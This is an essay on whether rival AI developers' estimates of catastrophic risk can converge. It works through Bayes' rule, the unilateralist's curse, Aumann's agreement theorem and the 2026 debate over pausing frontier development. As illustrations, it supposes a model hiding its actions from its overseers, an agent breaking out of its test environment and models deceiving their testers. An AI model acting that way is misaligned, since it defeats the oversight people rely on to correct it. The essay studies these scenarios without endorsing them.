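# Whether shared evidence can make rival AI developers' risk estimates converge

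## Why the most optimistic developer's estimate matters

A handful of companies, known in the industry as developers or labs, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. The leaders of these companies see many of the same test results and incident reports, but they disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Some of them want the whole industry to slow down. Whether shared evidence could bring their estimates together is a question in probability theory, but it also matters in practice because any slowdown currently depends on what each company believes.

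A voluntary pause (a halt or deliberate delay in training or releasing more capable models) lasts only if the developer least worried about the risk also wants it. Suppose that five developers can each keep training more capable models whatever the others do, and that four of them want to halt for a year. If those four halt and the fifth continues, after some months they will be behind a rival they consider reckless, which gives each of them a reason to start again.

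Events in the autumn of 2026 came close to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to an Associated Press round-up carried by Boston 25 News. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, writing that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace. The agency noted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and a White House anxious about China all discourage this. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026), so restraint was still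 voluntary.

### Putting numbers on the disagreement

A risk estimate is the probability that a person or company gives to a stated catastrophe from AI within a stated time, such as a 1% chance that humans lose control of AI systems by 2040. The claim that "AI is dangerous" is too vague to count, because two people who agree with it may give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

A developer's prior is its estimate before it sees a piece of evidence, and its posterior is its estimate after taking that evidence into account. Calculating the posterior from the prior is easiest in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 1%, for example, is odds of 1 to 99.

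Now let evaluators test a new model and catch it hiding its actions from the people who oversee it. A developer reckons that such a finding would turn up half the time if the danger is real, and one time in ten if it is not. Dividing 50% by 10% gives 5. That number is the likelihood ratio of the finding: how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then takes one line:

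posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A developer with a prior of 1% has posterior odds of 1/99 × 5 = 5/99, which is a posterior probability of 5/104, or about 4.8%.

Suppose a developer would accept a pause once its risk estimate reached 5%. This figure is only an illustration, and a real threshold would depend on what the company would gain or lose by stopping. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so to reach that threshold, a developer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/19 divided by its prior odds.

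| Prior | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 5% | Highest probability the evidence can have if the danger is not real | Posterior after one finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | about 5 | 19% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | about 53 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | about 526 | 0.19% | 0.05% |

Suppose a fairly strong test result raises both developers' odds fivefold. The developer at 1% moves to about 4.8%, almost to the threshold, but the developer at 0.01% moves only to about 0.05%.

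The fourth column shows why the estimate in the bottom row is so hard to shift. Evidence can be at most 100% probable if the danger is real, so a likelihood ratio of 526 requires evidence that the developer thinks has less than a 0.2% chance of appearing if the danger is not real. Most laboratory test results have some innocent explanation, such as a badly built test, an odd prompt or a bug, that a sceptic would give more than a one in five hundred chance.

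Smaller findings can add up, because the likelihood ratios of independent findings multiply. Four such findings with a ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 625, which is enough even for the bottom row. Four teams running the same test on the same model would supply much less evidence, because a flaw in the test would mislead all four. The required ratios also depend on the threshold, and each would slightly more than double if developers would pause only at 10%.

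### The unilateralist's curse

The most optimistic developer may be right, but there is reason to suspect that it will often be mistaken. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that could each cool the Earth by spraying sulfate aerosols. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, which affects the whole planet.

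In their model, N agents consider the same step. Its true value, positive or negative, is unknown and is the same whoever takes it. Each agent sees that value plus an independent random error, and acts if the sum is above zero. If the step is harmful, each agent has some probability p of acting by mistake. All N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

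If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The chance is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. These figures hold even if every developer is careful and wants what is best for everyone.

The unilateralist's curse arises because whether a step is taken depends on the highest estimate of its value, not the average. For AI, that means the lowest risk estimate. If five developers put the risk at 20%, 15%, 10%, 8% and 0.1%, the average is above 10%, twice the illustrative 5% threshold, but the fifth still goes ahead. The effect runs in only one direction, because when a step is good, somebody else will take it even if a few overcautious agents don't.

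Shared evidence can remove the part of the problem that comes from independent errors. If the errors in the example follow a normal distribution, and the five developers pool what they know and act on the average of their five estimates, the chance of taking the harmful step falls from 41% to about 0.2%, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Bostrom and colleagues therefore treat sharing data and reasoning as a first line of defence. They also describe a correction that requires no communication. An agent's decision to go ahead makes a difference only when everyone else has held back, and in that case its estimate is the highest in the group and probably too high. The agent should therefore act only if its estimate is above zero by some margin. With four agents, and errors as large as the natural spread in the value of such steps, the best margin is one standard deviation.

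Pooling evidence can cancel errors, but it does not remove a difference in starting assumptions. If two developers with priors of 1% and 0.01% study the same finding and agree that its likelihood ratio is 5, they end at 4.8% and 0.05%. The more worried developer's odds are 101 times the other's both before and after the finding. Bostrom and colleagues concede that consensus "can remain elusive" even among people who have all the facts and have talked them through. They mention Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents cannot disagree if they have identical priors and their posteriors are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), but they consider the assumption of identical priors problematic.

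The model fits AI developers loosely in places. Companies that read the same papers and hire from one another will tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one of the five errs is somewhere between 10% (identical errors) and 41% (independent ones). A larger mismatch is that the model's agents act for the common good, whereas real developers have shareholders and rivals, and a company might take a harmful step even if its risk estimate is accurate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI, where the least cautious actor determines the outcome, and adds that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

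Another objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply to the 2016 paper, argues that much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom a vote of their peers would have stopped. The 2016 paper grants this point, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. It answers that successes may be easier to remember than failures such as that of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. The objection has some force as a defence of dissent in general. It is weaker for AI, because nobody could undo the feared outcome and the curse is most severe for irreversible steps.

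### Danger, the effect of a pause, and the decision

The 5% threshold is too simple, because a risk estimate alone doesn't determine a decision. Developers may agree on how great the danger is, how much a pause would reduce it, or whether to pause, without agreeing on the other two.

Two developers might both put the risk at 10% but disagree about how much a year's delay would reduce it. One expects the risk to fall to 4%, because researchers would use the year to learn how to control the models. The other expects it to fall to 9.5%, because it thinks the useful lessons come only from building the next model.

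Amodei changed his mind largely because his estimate of this second quantity changed. He writes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because developers could have done little with the extra time. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently in the world, and studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models are rich enough to learn from, so an extra year or two spent on alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions) could greatly reduce the risk.

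People who take the danger seriously also disagree about this quantity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices, and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), grants that bad practice makes things worse but calls the standard Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". To settle this, they would need evidence about how well careful practice works on systems far more capable than any that exist. More evidence that today's models misbehave would not be enough.

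The decision can differ from what either estimate would suggest. Part 2 calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but the same essay announces a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining (the first stage of training) for Anthropic's next model. By the definition used above, the delay is a pause, though a short one by a single company. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

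Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives a numerical version of the reasoning he attributes to Anthropic. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that things go right if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping alone raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. If a new finding worsened both figures by ten points, the risks would be 30% and 50%, and stopping alone would look just as bad. The rival may well hold the same estimates with the roles reversed, in which case both continue while agreeing about how dangerous the race is. Dearnaley's figures are his own guesses, but the argument does not depend on their exact values.

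Formal models support the same conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes rivals who race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), however, a mutual pause becomes stable once the winner's advantage is small enough.

Zuckerberg has argued publicly that each lab faces significant liability and can take its own precautions. He may think the danger is small, or he may think it is large but that coordination is useless. His statement gives no risk estimate that would show which he believes. Evidence of danger would change his position only if he thinks the danger is small.

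Developers can also agree on what to do while their risk estimates still differ. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues cite it as a case of people overcoming the unilateralist's curse by deferring to a group procedure, which participants must follow even if they disagree with the result. Legislation of the sort Amodei now wants would similarly bind the least worried American company, whatever its risk estimate. But Bostrom and colleagues also point out that national laws create a new unilateralist situation between nations, where the government most optimistic about a step is the most likely to allow it.

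## Aumann's agreement theorem, worked for two developers

Two developers who start from the same prior, unlike those with different priors, cannot go on disagreeing if both reason correctly and their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The mathematician Robert Aumann (1976) proved this in *Agreeing to Disagree*, a four-page note he published "with some diffidence" because he considered the result mathematically trivial. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across the note in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

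The theorem concerns two agents who estimate the probability of the same event, such as "this training method is dangerous". They must have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each must reach its posterior by applying Bayes' rule to its private information. The two posteriors must also be common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows both numbers, knows that the other knows both, and so on without end. Under these conditions the two posteriors are equal, even if the agents have seen entirely different evidence and reveal none of it.

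### Knowing a rival's estimate is not enough

Aumann defines knowledge in terms of states, which are all the ways the world might be. An agent's information divides the states into groups, and this division is called a partition. The agent can tell which group contains the true state, but cannot tell the states within that group apart. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state in that group.

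Take four equally likely states, with a training method that is dangerous in states 1 and 4 and safe in states 2 and 3. Developer A's test separates states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4. Developer B's test detects only state 4. (The numbers are Aumann's, the story is added.)

| True state | Method | What A can tell | A's estimate of danger | What B can tell | B's estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
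| 1 | dangerous | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | safe | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | safe | 3 or 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | dangerous | 3 or 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is 2. A's estimate is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. A knows B's estimate because B would estimate 1/3 in either state 1 or state 2. B knows A's estimate because A estimates 1/2 in every state. So each developer knows the other's estimate, but the estimates still differ.

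This does not contradict the theorem, because the estimates are not common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 A could not rule out state 4, where B would be certain of danger. B therefore doesn't know whether A knows B's estimate.

Liang (2022) gives a quick way to check for common knowledge in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. The two partitions are written as rows, one above the other, and an ant is placed on the true state. The ant can walk anywhere within a group, and it can cross between the rows without changing state. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state the ant can reach. From state 2, the ant can walk to 3 in B's row, cross to A's row and walk to 4. B's estimate is not common knowledge in state 2, because it is 1/3 there but 1 in state 4.

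B now announces publicly that its estimate is 1/3. A already knew this, so it learns nothing new about the method. But both developers now know that the announcement has ruled out state 4. If the true state were 3, A would conclude that the method is safe and lower its estimate to zero. A instead repeats its estimate of 1/2, so B learns that the state is 1 or 2 and raises its estimate to 1/2, which ends the disagreement.

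### The proof

Let P be the set of states the ant can reach from the true state. Suppose it is common knowledge that A's estimate is a and B's estimate is b.

1. P is made up of whole groups from A's partition, because the ant can walk all over any group it enters. It is also made up of whole groups from B's partition.
2. A's estimate is common knowledge, so it equals a in every one of A's groups inside P.
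3. An estimate of a means that the dangerous states account for a fraction a of that group's total probability. If this holds for every one of A's groups inside P, the dangerous states account for a fraction a of P as a whole.
4. By the same reasoning with B's groups, the dangerous states account for a fraction b of P.
5. P has only one such fraction, so a = b.

A school works the same way. If every class is 40% girls, the school is 40% girls, so if the head teacher sorts the same pupils into sports teams, the teams cannot all be 30% girls.

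Steps 3 and 4 rely on the common prior, because A and B use the same probabilities for the states there. With different priors, a would be the fraction calculated from A's probabilities and b the fraction calculated from B's, so the two could differ.

### Two private tests

Developers A and B are considering the same new training method, and each has a prior of 10% that it is dangerous. Each runs a private test that raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if the method is dangerous and 0.1 if it is not. The tests err independently. Both developers know all this, but neither sees the other's result. On average, 1,000 such situations would produce the following results.

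| Test results | Method dangerous | Method safe | Probability of danger given both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests raise an alarm | 64 | 9 | 87.7% |
| Only A's test raises an alarm | 16 | 81 | 16.5% |
| Only B's test raises an alarm | 16 | 81 | 16.5% |
| Neither test raises an alarm | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |

Suppose A's test raises an alarm and B's does not. A knows only that it is in one of the top two rows, which hold 170 situations, 80 of them dangerous, so it estimates the risk at 80/170, or 47.1%. B knows only that it is in one of the two rows where its test stayed quiet, which hold 830 situations, 20 of them dangerous, so it estimates the risk at 20/830, or 2.4%.

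Each developer then states only its estimate. B works out that only an alarm could have raised A's estimate to 47.1%, and A works out that only a quiet test could have lowered B's to 2.4%. Both now know they are in the second row, so both arrive at 16/97, or 16.5%. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a quiet test has one of 0.2/0.9 = 2/9, so the posterior odds are 1/9 × 8 × 2/9 = 16/81.

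The average of 47.1% and 2.4% is 24.7%, so the developers have not just averaged their estimates. If both tests raise alarms, both developers start at 47.1% and seem to agree already, so averaging would change nothing. But when they compare estimates, each learns of a second alarm, and both estimates rise to 87.7%. If both tests are quiet, both estimates fall from 2.4% to 0.5%.

In the case of one alarm, B alone would have carried on at the illustrative 5% threshold used earlier, but the exchange raises its estimate to 16.5%, so it would stop. Honest exchange can also make a worried developer less worried. If a third developer with the same prior runs the same kind of test and it stays quiet, the odds fall to 1/9 × 8 × 2/9 × 2/9 = 32/729. All three then settle at 4.2%, which is below the threshold, and A drops its support for a pause.

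Agents who satisfy the theorem's conditions also expect to influence each other far more than most people do. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines Bob giving a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replying with 90%. The economist Robin Hanson showed that Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Similarly, when developer A announces 47.1%, it thinks there is a 43% chance that B also had an alarm and will go to 87.7%, and a 57% chance that B's test was quiet and B will go to 16.5%. A therefore expects B's next estimate to average 47.1%, the same as its own. Few executives who publish a risk estimate can expect their rivals to defer to them that much.

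### Agreement after repeated announcements

One exchange was enough for the two tests because each estimate could have come from only one result. In other cases the agents have to keep exchanging estimates. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two agents with a shared prior and finite partitions reach the same posterior after finitely many steps if they take turns announcing and revising their posteriors. Each informative announcement splits at least one group of states into smaller groups, and a finite partition can split only finitely many times. Once no announcement splits anything, the estimates are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies. Liang puts the number of steps below the total number of groups in the two partitions.

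Exchanging estimates can bring two people closer to agreement even when neither estimate changes at first. Liang's example has nine equally likely states, and the true state is 1. Bob and Carly are estimating the probability that the true state is 3 or 4. Bob's groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Carly's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}.

Bob announces 1/3 and Carly announces 1/2. Neither learns anything, because each already knew that the other would give that number. They announce again, and Bob repeats 1/3. Carly can now infer that he is in {1, 2, 3}. If he had been in {4, 5, 6}, he would have learned from her first announcement that the state was 4 and raised his estimate to 1. She lowers her estimate to 1/3, and they agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two agents can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any chosen number of rounds before one of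 them revises theirs.

The developers may agree on a different estimate from the one they would reach by pooling their data. Suppose a training method has two independent features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and is dangerous if both are present or both are absent. Each developer has tested for a different feature and found it. Both put the probability of danger at 50%, and repeatedly announcing their estimates to each other will not change that. If they shared their test results, both would be certain that the method is dangerous.

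Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis add that such cases are rare. Under their assumptions, the agents reach the pooled-data estimate in one step with probability 1. Different findings almost always lead to different estimates, so an exact number reveals the finding behind it. Executives don't give exact numbers, though. An estimate of "somewhere between 5% and 20%" could follow from many different findings, so a rival who hears it learns much less than the model assumes.

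An outsider also can't easily tell whether two people are reasoning well. *Rational Dialogues* proves that any finite exchange of estimates could come from two rational agents, as long as neither claims to be completely certain. In one example, two parties take turns, each states 25% twice, and then both jump to 75%. If one party does claim certainty and both are rational, the other must agree at once. So even if two chief executives repeat conflicting estimates for three years, the record cannot by itself prove that either is irrational.

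### How many messages agreement takes

Aaronson showed that if two agents with a shared prior take turns announcing their current estimates, then after at most 1/(δε²) messages their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as calculated from that prior. He had begun his work suspecting that real people fail to agree because agreement takes too many messages, but found that this was not the reason.

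Two agents need at most 1/(0.25 × 0.25²) = 64 messages to have at least a 75% chance of bringing their estimates within 25 percentage points of each other. They need at most 1,000 to have a 90% chance of coming within 10 points. These limits don't depend on how much each agent has read. As long as the agents are likely to disagree by more than ε, each message tends to move an estimate up or down by about that much, and an estimate that keeps moving in steps of that size soon reaches 0 or 1. If the agents replace exact figures with "high", "medium" or "low", relative to what an outsider following the conversation would estimate, the limit increases only by a constant factor, though that factor is large in Aaronson's proof.

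The bound is less useful for small risks, because ε is a difference in percentage points. Developers at 0.01% and 5% are already within 10 points, yet the first would continue and the second would pause. To agree within one point with 90% probability, they might need up to 100,000 messages. This is a worst case, and the two developers with private tests needed only two messages.

Working out each estimate also takes computation. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians so well that no outside referee could reliably tell the difference. The computation required does not depend on how much the agents know, but it grows so fast with the required accuracy that he calls the procedure impractical. He still concludes that complexity is not the main obstacle to agreement, and points instead to the assumption of a common prior.

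### Nearly common knowledge

No real group has common knowledge in the strict sense, which requires endless levels of "I know that you know". Dov Monderer and Dov Samet therefore replaced knowledge with belief to at least some probability p. Agents have common p-belief of a fact when some event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, each agent assigns a probability of at least p to the event and at least p to the fact.

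Monderer and Samet proved that if two agents share a prior and have common p-belief of their posteriors, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, reduced the limit to 1 − p and showed that no lower limit holds in general. If p is 0.95, the two estimates can differ by at most five percentage points.

His example for p = 0.9 has three states with probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11, and the method is dangerous in the first two. A cannot tell the first state from the second, and B cannot tell the second from the third. If the second state is true, A is certain of danger while B puts it at 90%. They hold this pair of estimates only in the second state, and each then considers that state 90% likely.

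*Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) extends the result to agents whose beliefs are not ordinary probabilities, such as agents who only rank possibilities by plausibility. An agreement theorem may therefore still apply to an executive who declines to put a number on the risk. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves similar limits for a different measure of how close people are to common knowledge. It also covers people who hear each other's estimates through a noisy channel, which is roughly the position of companies that learn about each other from interviews and press reports.

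These limits, like Aaronson's, are in percentage points. Common 0.99-belief allows a difference of one point, so developers at 1% and 0.01% are within the limit even though their odds differ by a factor of 101. Common p-belief is also harder to reach than it may seem. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* proves that two people can each believe a fact with high probability, believe with high probability that the other believes it, and so on at every level, and still not have common p-belief.

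Near-common knowledge can also be insufficient for joint action. Liang describes the email game, a 1989 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, which can be applied to a pause by two developers. Both gain from pausing together if a danger is real, but a developer that pauses alone loses more than it would have gained from a joint pause. Both initially think the danger is probably not real. Developer A then learns whether it is. If the danger is real, A's server automatically emails B, B's server confirms, A's server confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email goes missing, which is unlikely at each step.

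If A does not pause when there is no danger, then in the model's only equilibrium neither developer ever pauses, however many emails get through. If B receives nothing, there was probably no danger to report, so B continues. If A sends one email and gets no reply, B probably never received it, so A continues too. The same argument applies to every later email. A meeting avoids the problem because two people who witness something together and see each other there immediately have common knowledge of it.

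### Real developers

When two developers know each other's estimates and still disagree, at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. Companies run tests that their rivals never see, but this private information alone cannot keep their estimates apart, because the theorem allows for it. A's alarm and B's quiet test were both secret, and the developers still reached agreement by honestly sharing two estimates. Secrecy can sustain disagreement when it stops a rival from inferring the finding from the estimate. B could infer A's alarm from the 47.1% estimate only because B knew how reliable A's test was and what A had believed beforehand.

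Aumann gives a case in which agreement is harder to reach. Two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted, and each tosses it in private. One sees a single head and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees a single tail and says 1/3. If both know that each had only one toss, they agree on 1/2 after sharing their estimates. But someone who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may reasonably give more weight to their own estimate, and they may need more rounds of announcements to agree. Similarly, a risk estimate of 20% might rest on an afternoon of testing or two years of it, and a rival who hears only the figure cannot tell which.

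The developers must also be estimating the probability of the same event. One executive might give 10% for "something going very badly wrong" this century while another gives 1% for human extinction by 2040, yet the two could agree on the probability of each event. Some executives state no figure, as in Zuckerberg's reply to Amodei, so a rival has no estimate to work backwards from.

An honest estimate from a rival is evidence in the same way as a test result. According to Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?*, quoted by Econlib, knowing someone's opinion provides "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". In the two-test example, hearing A's estimate of 47.1% has a likelihood ratio of 8 for B, the same as an alarm on B's own test. A developer that hears a high estimate from a competent rival needs a reason to leave its own estimate unchanged.

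One good reason is that the rival's estimate rests on evidence the developer has already counted. If A and B have both read the same published report of a single alarm, both are at 47.1% and should stay there. Treating the rival's figure as a second alarm would wrongly take them to 87.7%. Much of the evidence about AI risk is public, so a good part of what rivals believe may rest on evidence they have both already counted.

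The estimates can also stay apart because the rival may not be stating its real estimate. Suppose B wants to reassure investors and would announce 2.4% half of the time even after an alarm. The probability of a low figure from B is then 0.6 if the method is dangerous (0.2 from quiet tests and 0.4 from hidden alarms) and 0.95 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is about 0.63, compared with 0.22 if B were always honest, so A lowers its estimate only from 47.1% to 36%. If B really did have a quiet test, it still raises its own estimate to 16.5% when it hears A's honest figure. The remaining gap doesn't contradict the theorem, because A does not know B's real estimate.

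A should discount only the lower of the two figures B might announce. In this example B never exaggerates the danger, so an announcement of 47.1% means it had an alarm, and A should update fully, to 87.7%. When a company profits from reassurance, its admissions of high risk deserve more weight than its denials. An optimistic developer can also suspect a worried rival of exaggerating. If B believes that A would announce a high figure whatever its tests showed, perhaps to attract attention or to encourage regulation that would burden competitors, then A's announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and B stays at 2.4%.

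A developer may also think that its rival reasons badly. Aumann observed that people who respect each other still disagree heartily about probabilities, and suggested that they may suspect one another of systematic errors of judgement. He also passed on a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. That is a fair reason to discount an optimistic competitor's risk estimate when its revenue depends on continuing development. But the developer doing the discounting has revenue at stake too, and unless it has evidence that its own judgement is better, it has as much reason to doubt its own estimate as its rival's.

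## Why the same evidence can leave rational agents apart

Suppose two developers share every test result, incident report and log, so neither has to infer anything from the other's stated estimate. Unless they also have a common prior, their estimates can still stay apart, however much evidence they share. They may have started with different priors on the danger, they may disagree about what a finding means, and commercial interest may affect what they believe or what they say in public.

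### Different priors on the danger

Developer A starts with a risk estimate of 20% and developer B with 0.1%. Independent findings arrive one at a time, and both developers accept that each has a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Findings so far | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap in percentage points | A's odds divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 | about 250 |
| 1 | 71.4% | 1.0% | 70.4 | about 250 |
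| 2 | 96.2% | 9.1% | 87.1 | about 250 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 50.0% | 49.6 | about 250 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 90.9% | 9.0 | about 250 |

Bayes' rule multiplies both developers' odds by the same number, so their disagreement in odds stays constant, with A's odds about 250 times B's in every row. Someone measuring the gap in percentage points would think the evidence had driven the developers apart if they measured after the first finding, and reconciled them if they measured after the fourth.

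A pause depends on whether B's estimate crosses B's own threshold. At the illustrative 5% used earlier, it does so after the second finding, when the gap between the two estimates, in percentage points, is the widest in the table. Both developers can therefore want a pause while A puts the risk at 96% and B puts it at 9%. Reassuring evidence can also bring them to the same decision. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1/10 lowers A's estimate from 20% to 2.4% and B's from 0.1% to 0.01%, and then neither would pause.

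In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a precise version of the idea that enough shared evidence overwhelms a difference in priors. In their theorem, two agents, A and B, watch the same endless stream of data, and A gives a positive probability to every event to which B gives one. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, B is then certain that their forecasts of all future data will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks towards zero. If B also gives a positive probability to every event to which A gives one, A is certain of this too.

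Agents with precise theories can fail to converge without being dogmatic about the danger itself. If A is certain that exactly 10% of new models will fail some test, and B is certain that exactly 20% will, each gives probability zero to the long-run rate that the other expects. Even after a million tests, neither would change its forecast for the next one. A prior of exactly zero on the danger has a similar effect, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

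Even when the condition holds, the theorem doesn't specify how long merging takes, and it covers only forecasts of the data. Two developers might agree exactly on how often future models will deceive their testers but still disagree about whether such deception will ever lead to a catastrophe, because no series of tests includes the catastrophe itself.

### Different readings of the same finding

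Now suppose both developers start with a 5% estimate that the danger is real, and an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. A thinks the break-out had a 40% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 8. B thinks software has so many security flaws that the chances were 60% and 50%, a ratio of 1.2. A's estimate rises to 29.6% and B's to 5.9%.

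Strictly speaking, this is also a difference in priors, because each developer held its views about break-outs before the incident. But shared evidence doesn't change the ratio of developers' odds when they agree on likelihood ratios, whereas every new incident increases it when they disagree in this way. If four independent break-outs occur and the developers interpret each one as they did the first, A reaches 99.5% and B reaches 9.8%. Their odds, which began equal, then differ by a factor of almost 2,000.

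Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that long experience of break-outs can fail to settle how informative they are, even when people start out almost sure what the evidence means.

In their model, two people watch an endless public sequence of signals and try to learn which of two states is true. In the standard version, each knows how often each signal appears in each state, so both become certain of the truth by counting the signals. In the fragile version, each person is almost certain that the frequency of the signals will fall in one of two narrow bands, depending on the state, but allows a small chance that the signals are uninformative.

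The priors of 1/3 and 2/3 come from Acemoglu and colleagues, and the other details are illustrative. Developer A expects the share of tests that raise an alarm to fall in a one-point band around 70% if the danger is real, and around 30% if it is not. Developer B expects bands of the same width around 72% and 28%. Each developer also allows a 1% chance that the tests reveal nothing about the danger, in which case any rate of alarms is equally likely.

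| Share of tests that raise an alarm in the long run | A's final estimate of danger | B's final estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 67% |
| 28% | 33% | under 0.1% |

Before any testing, each developer is about 99% sure that it will learn the truth. Each is about as sure that the other will not learn it, because a rate inside its own band lies outside the other's. The other will then conclude that the tests are uninformative and go back to its prior. In every row, the estimates end at least 33 points apart. These developers satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition and come to agree on how often future tests will raise alarms, and they disagree only about what the alarms mean.

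Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty can break agreement in any standard model. Whether a particular kind of uncertainty does so depends on how quickly the probability of surprising frequencies falls. In their main example, agreement breaks down if this probability falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but holds if it falls quickly, as in a normal distribution.

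More alarms do not always mean more danger, because too many can suggest that the test is faulty. Suppose inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three is close to proof. But if they find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments or the local geology. Similarly, a test that flagged deception in three leading AI models would be alarming, but if it also flagged deception in every tiny model too weak to deceive anyone, the test would probably be faulty. Two developers might disagree about when to start doubting the test, and their risk estimates would then diverge as positive results accumulated.

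The paper also shows that if the uncertainty is small enough, the two people's estimates become very close and stay close for a long time before they separate. This happens because a moderate number of signals gives only coarse information, which both people read in the same way. Developers will only ever see a moderate number of incidents, so this result fits them better than one about endless sequences. But it requires small uncertainty, and the gap between 8 and 1.2 is large. There is also no record of past AI catastrophes, so nobody can check how often a break-out comes before one.

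### When opposite updates are rational

The same evidence can also push two rational people in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is stronger.

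If the probability of a finding depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, and two people agree on those probabilities, they also agree on the likelihood ratio and must update in the same direction, whatever their priors. They can update in opposite directions if the finding also depends on a third factor, such as who is playing white in a chess game, and they have different beliefs about that factor.

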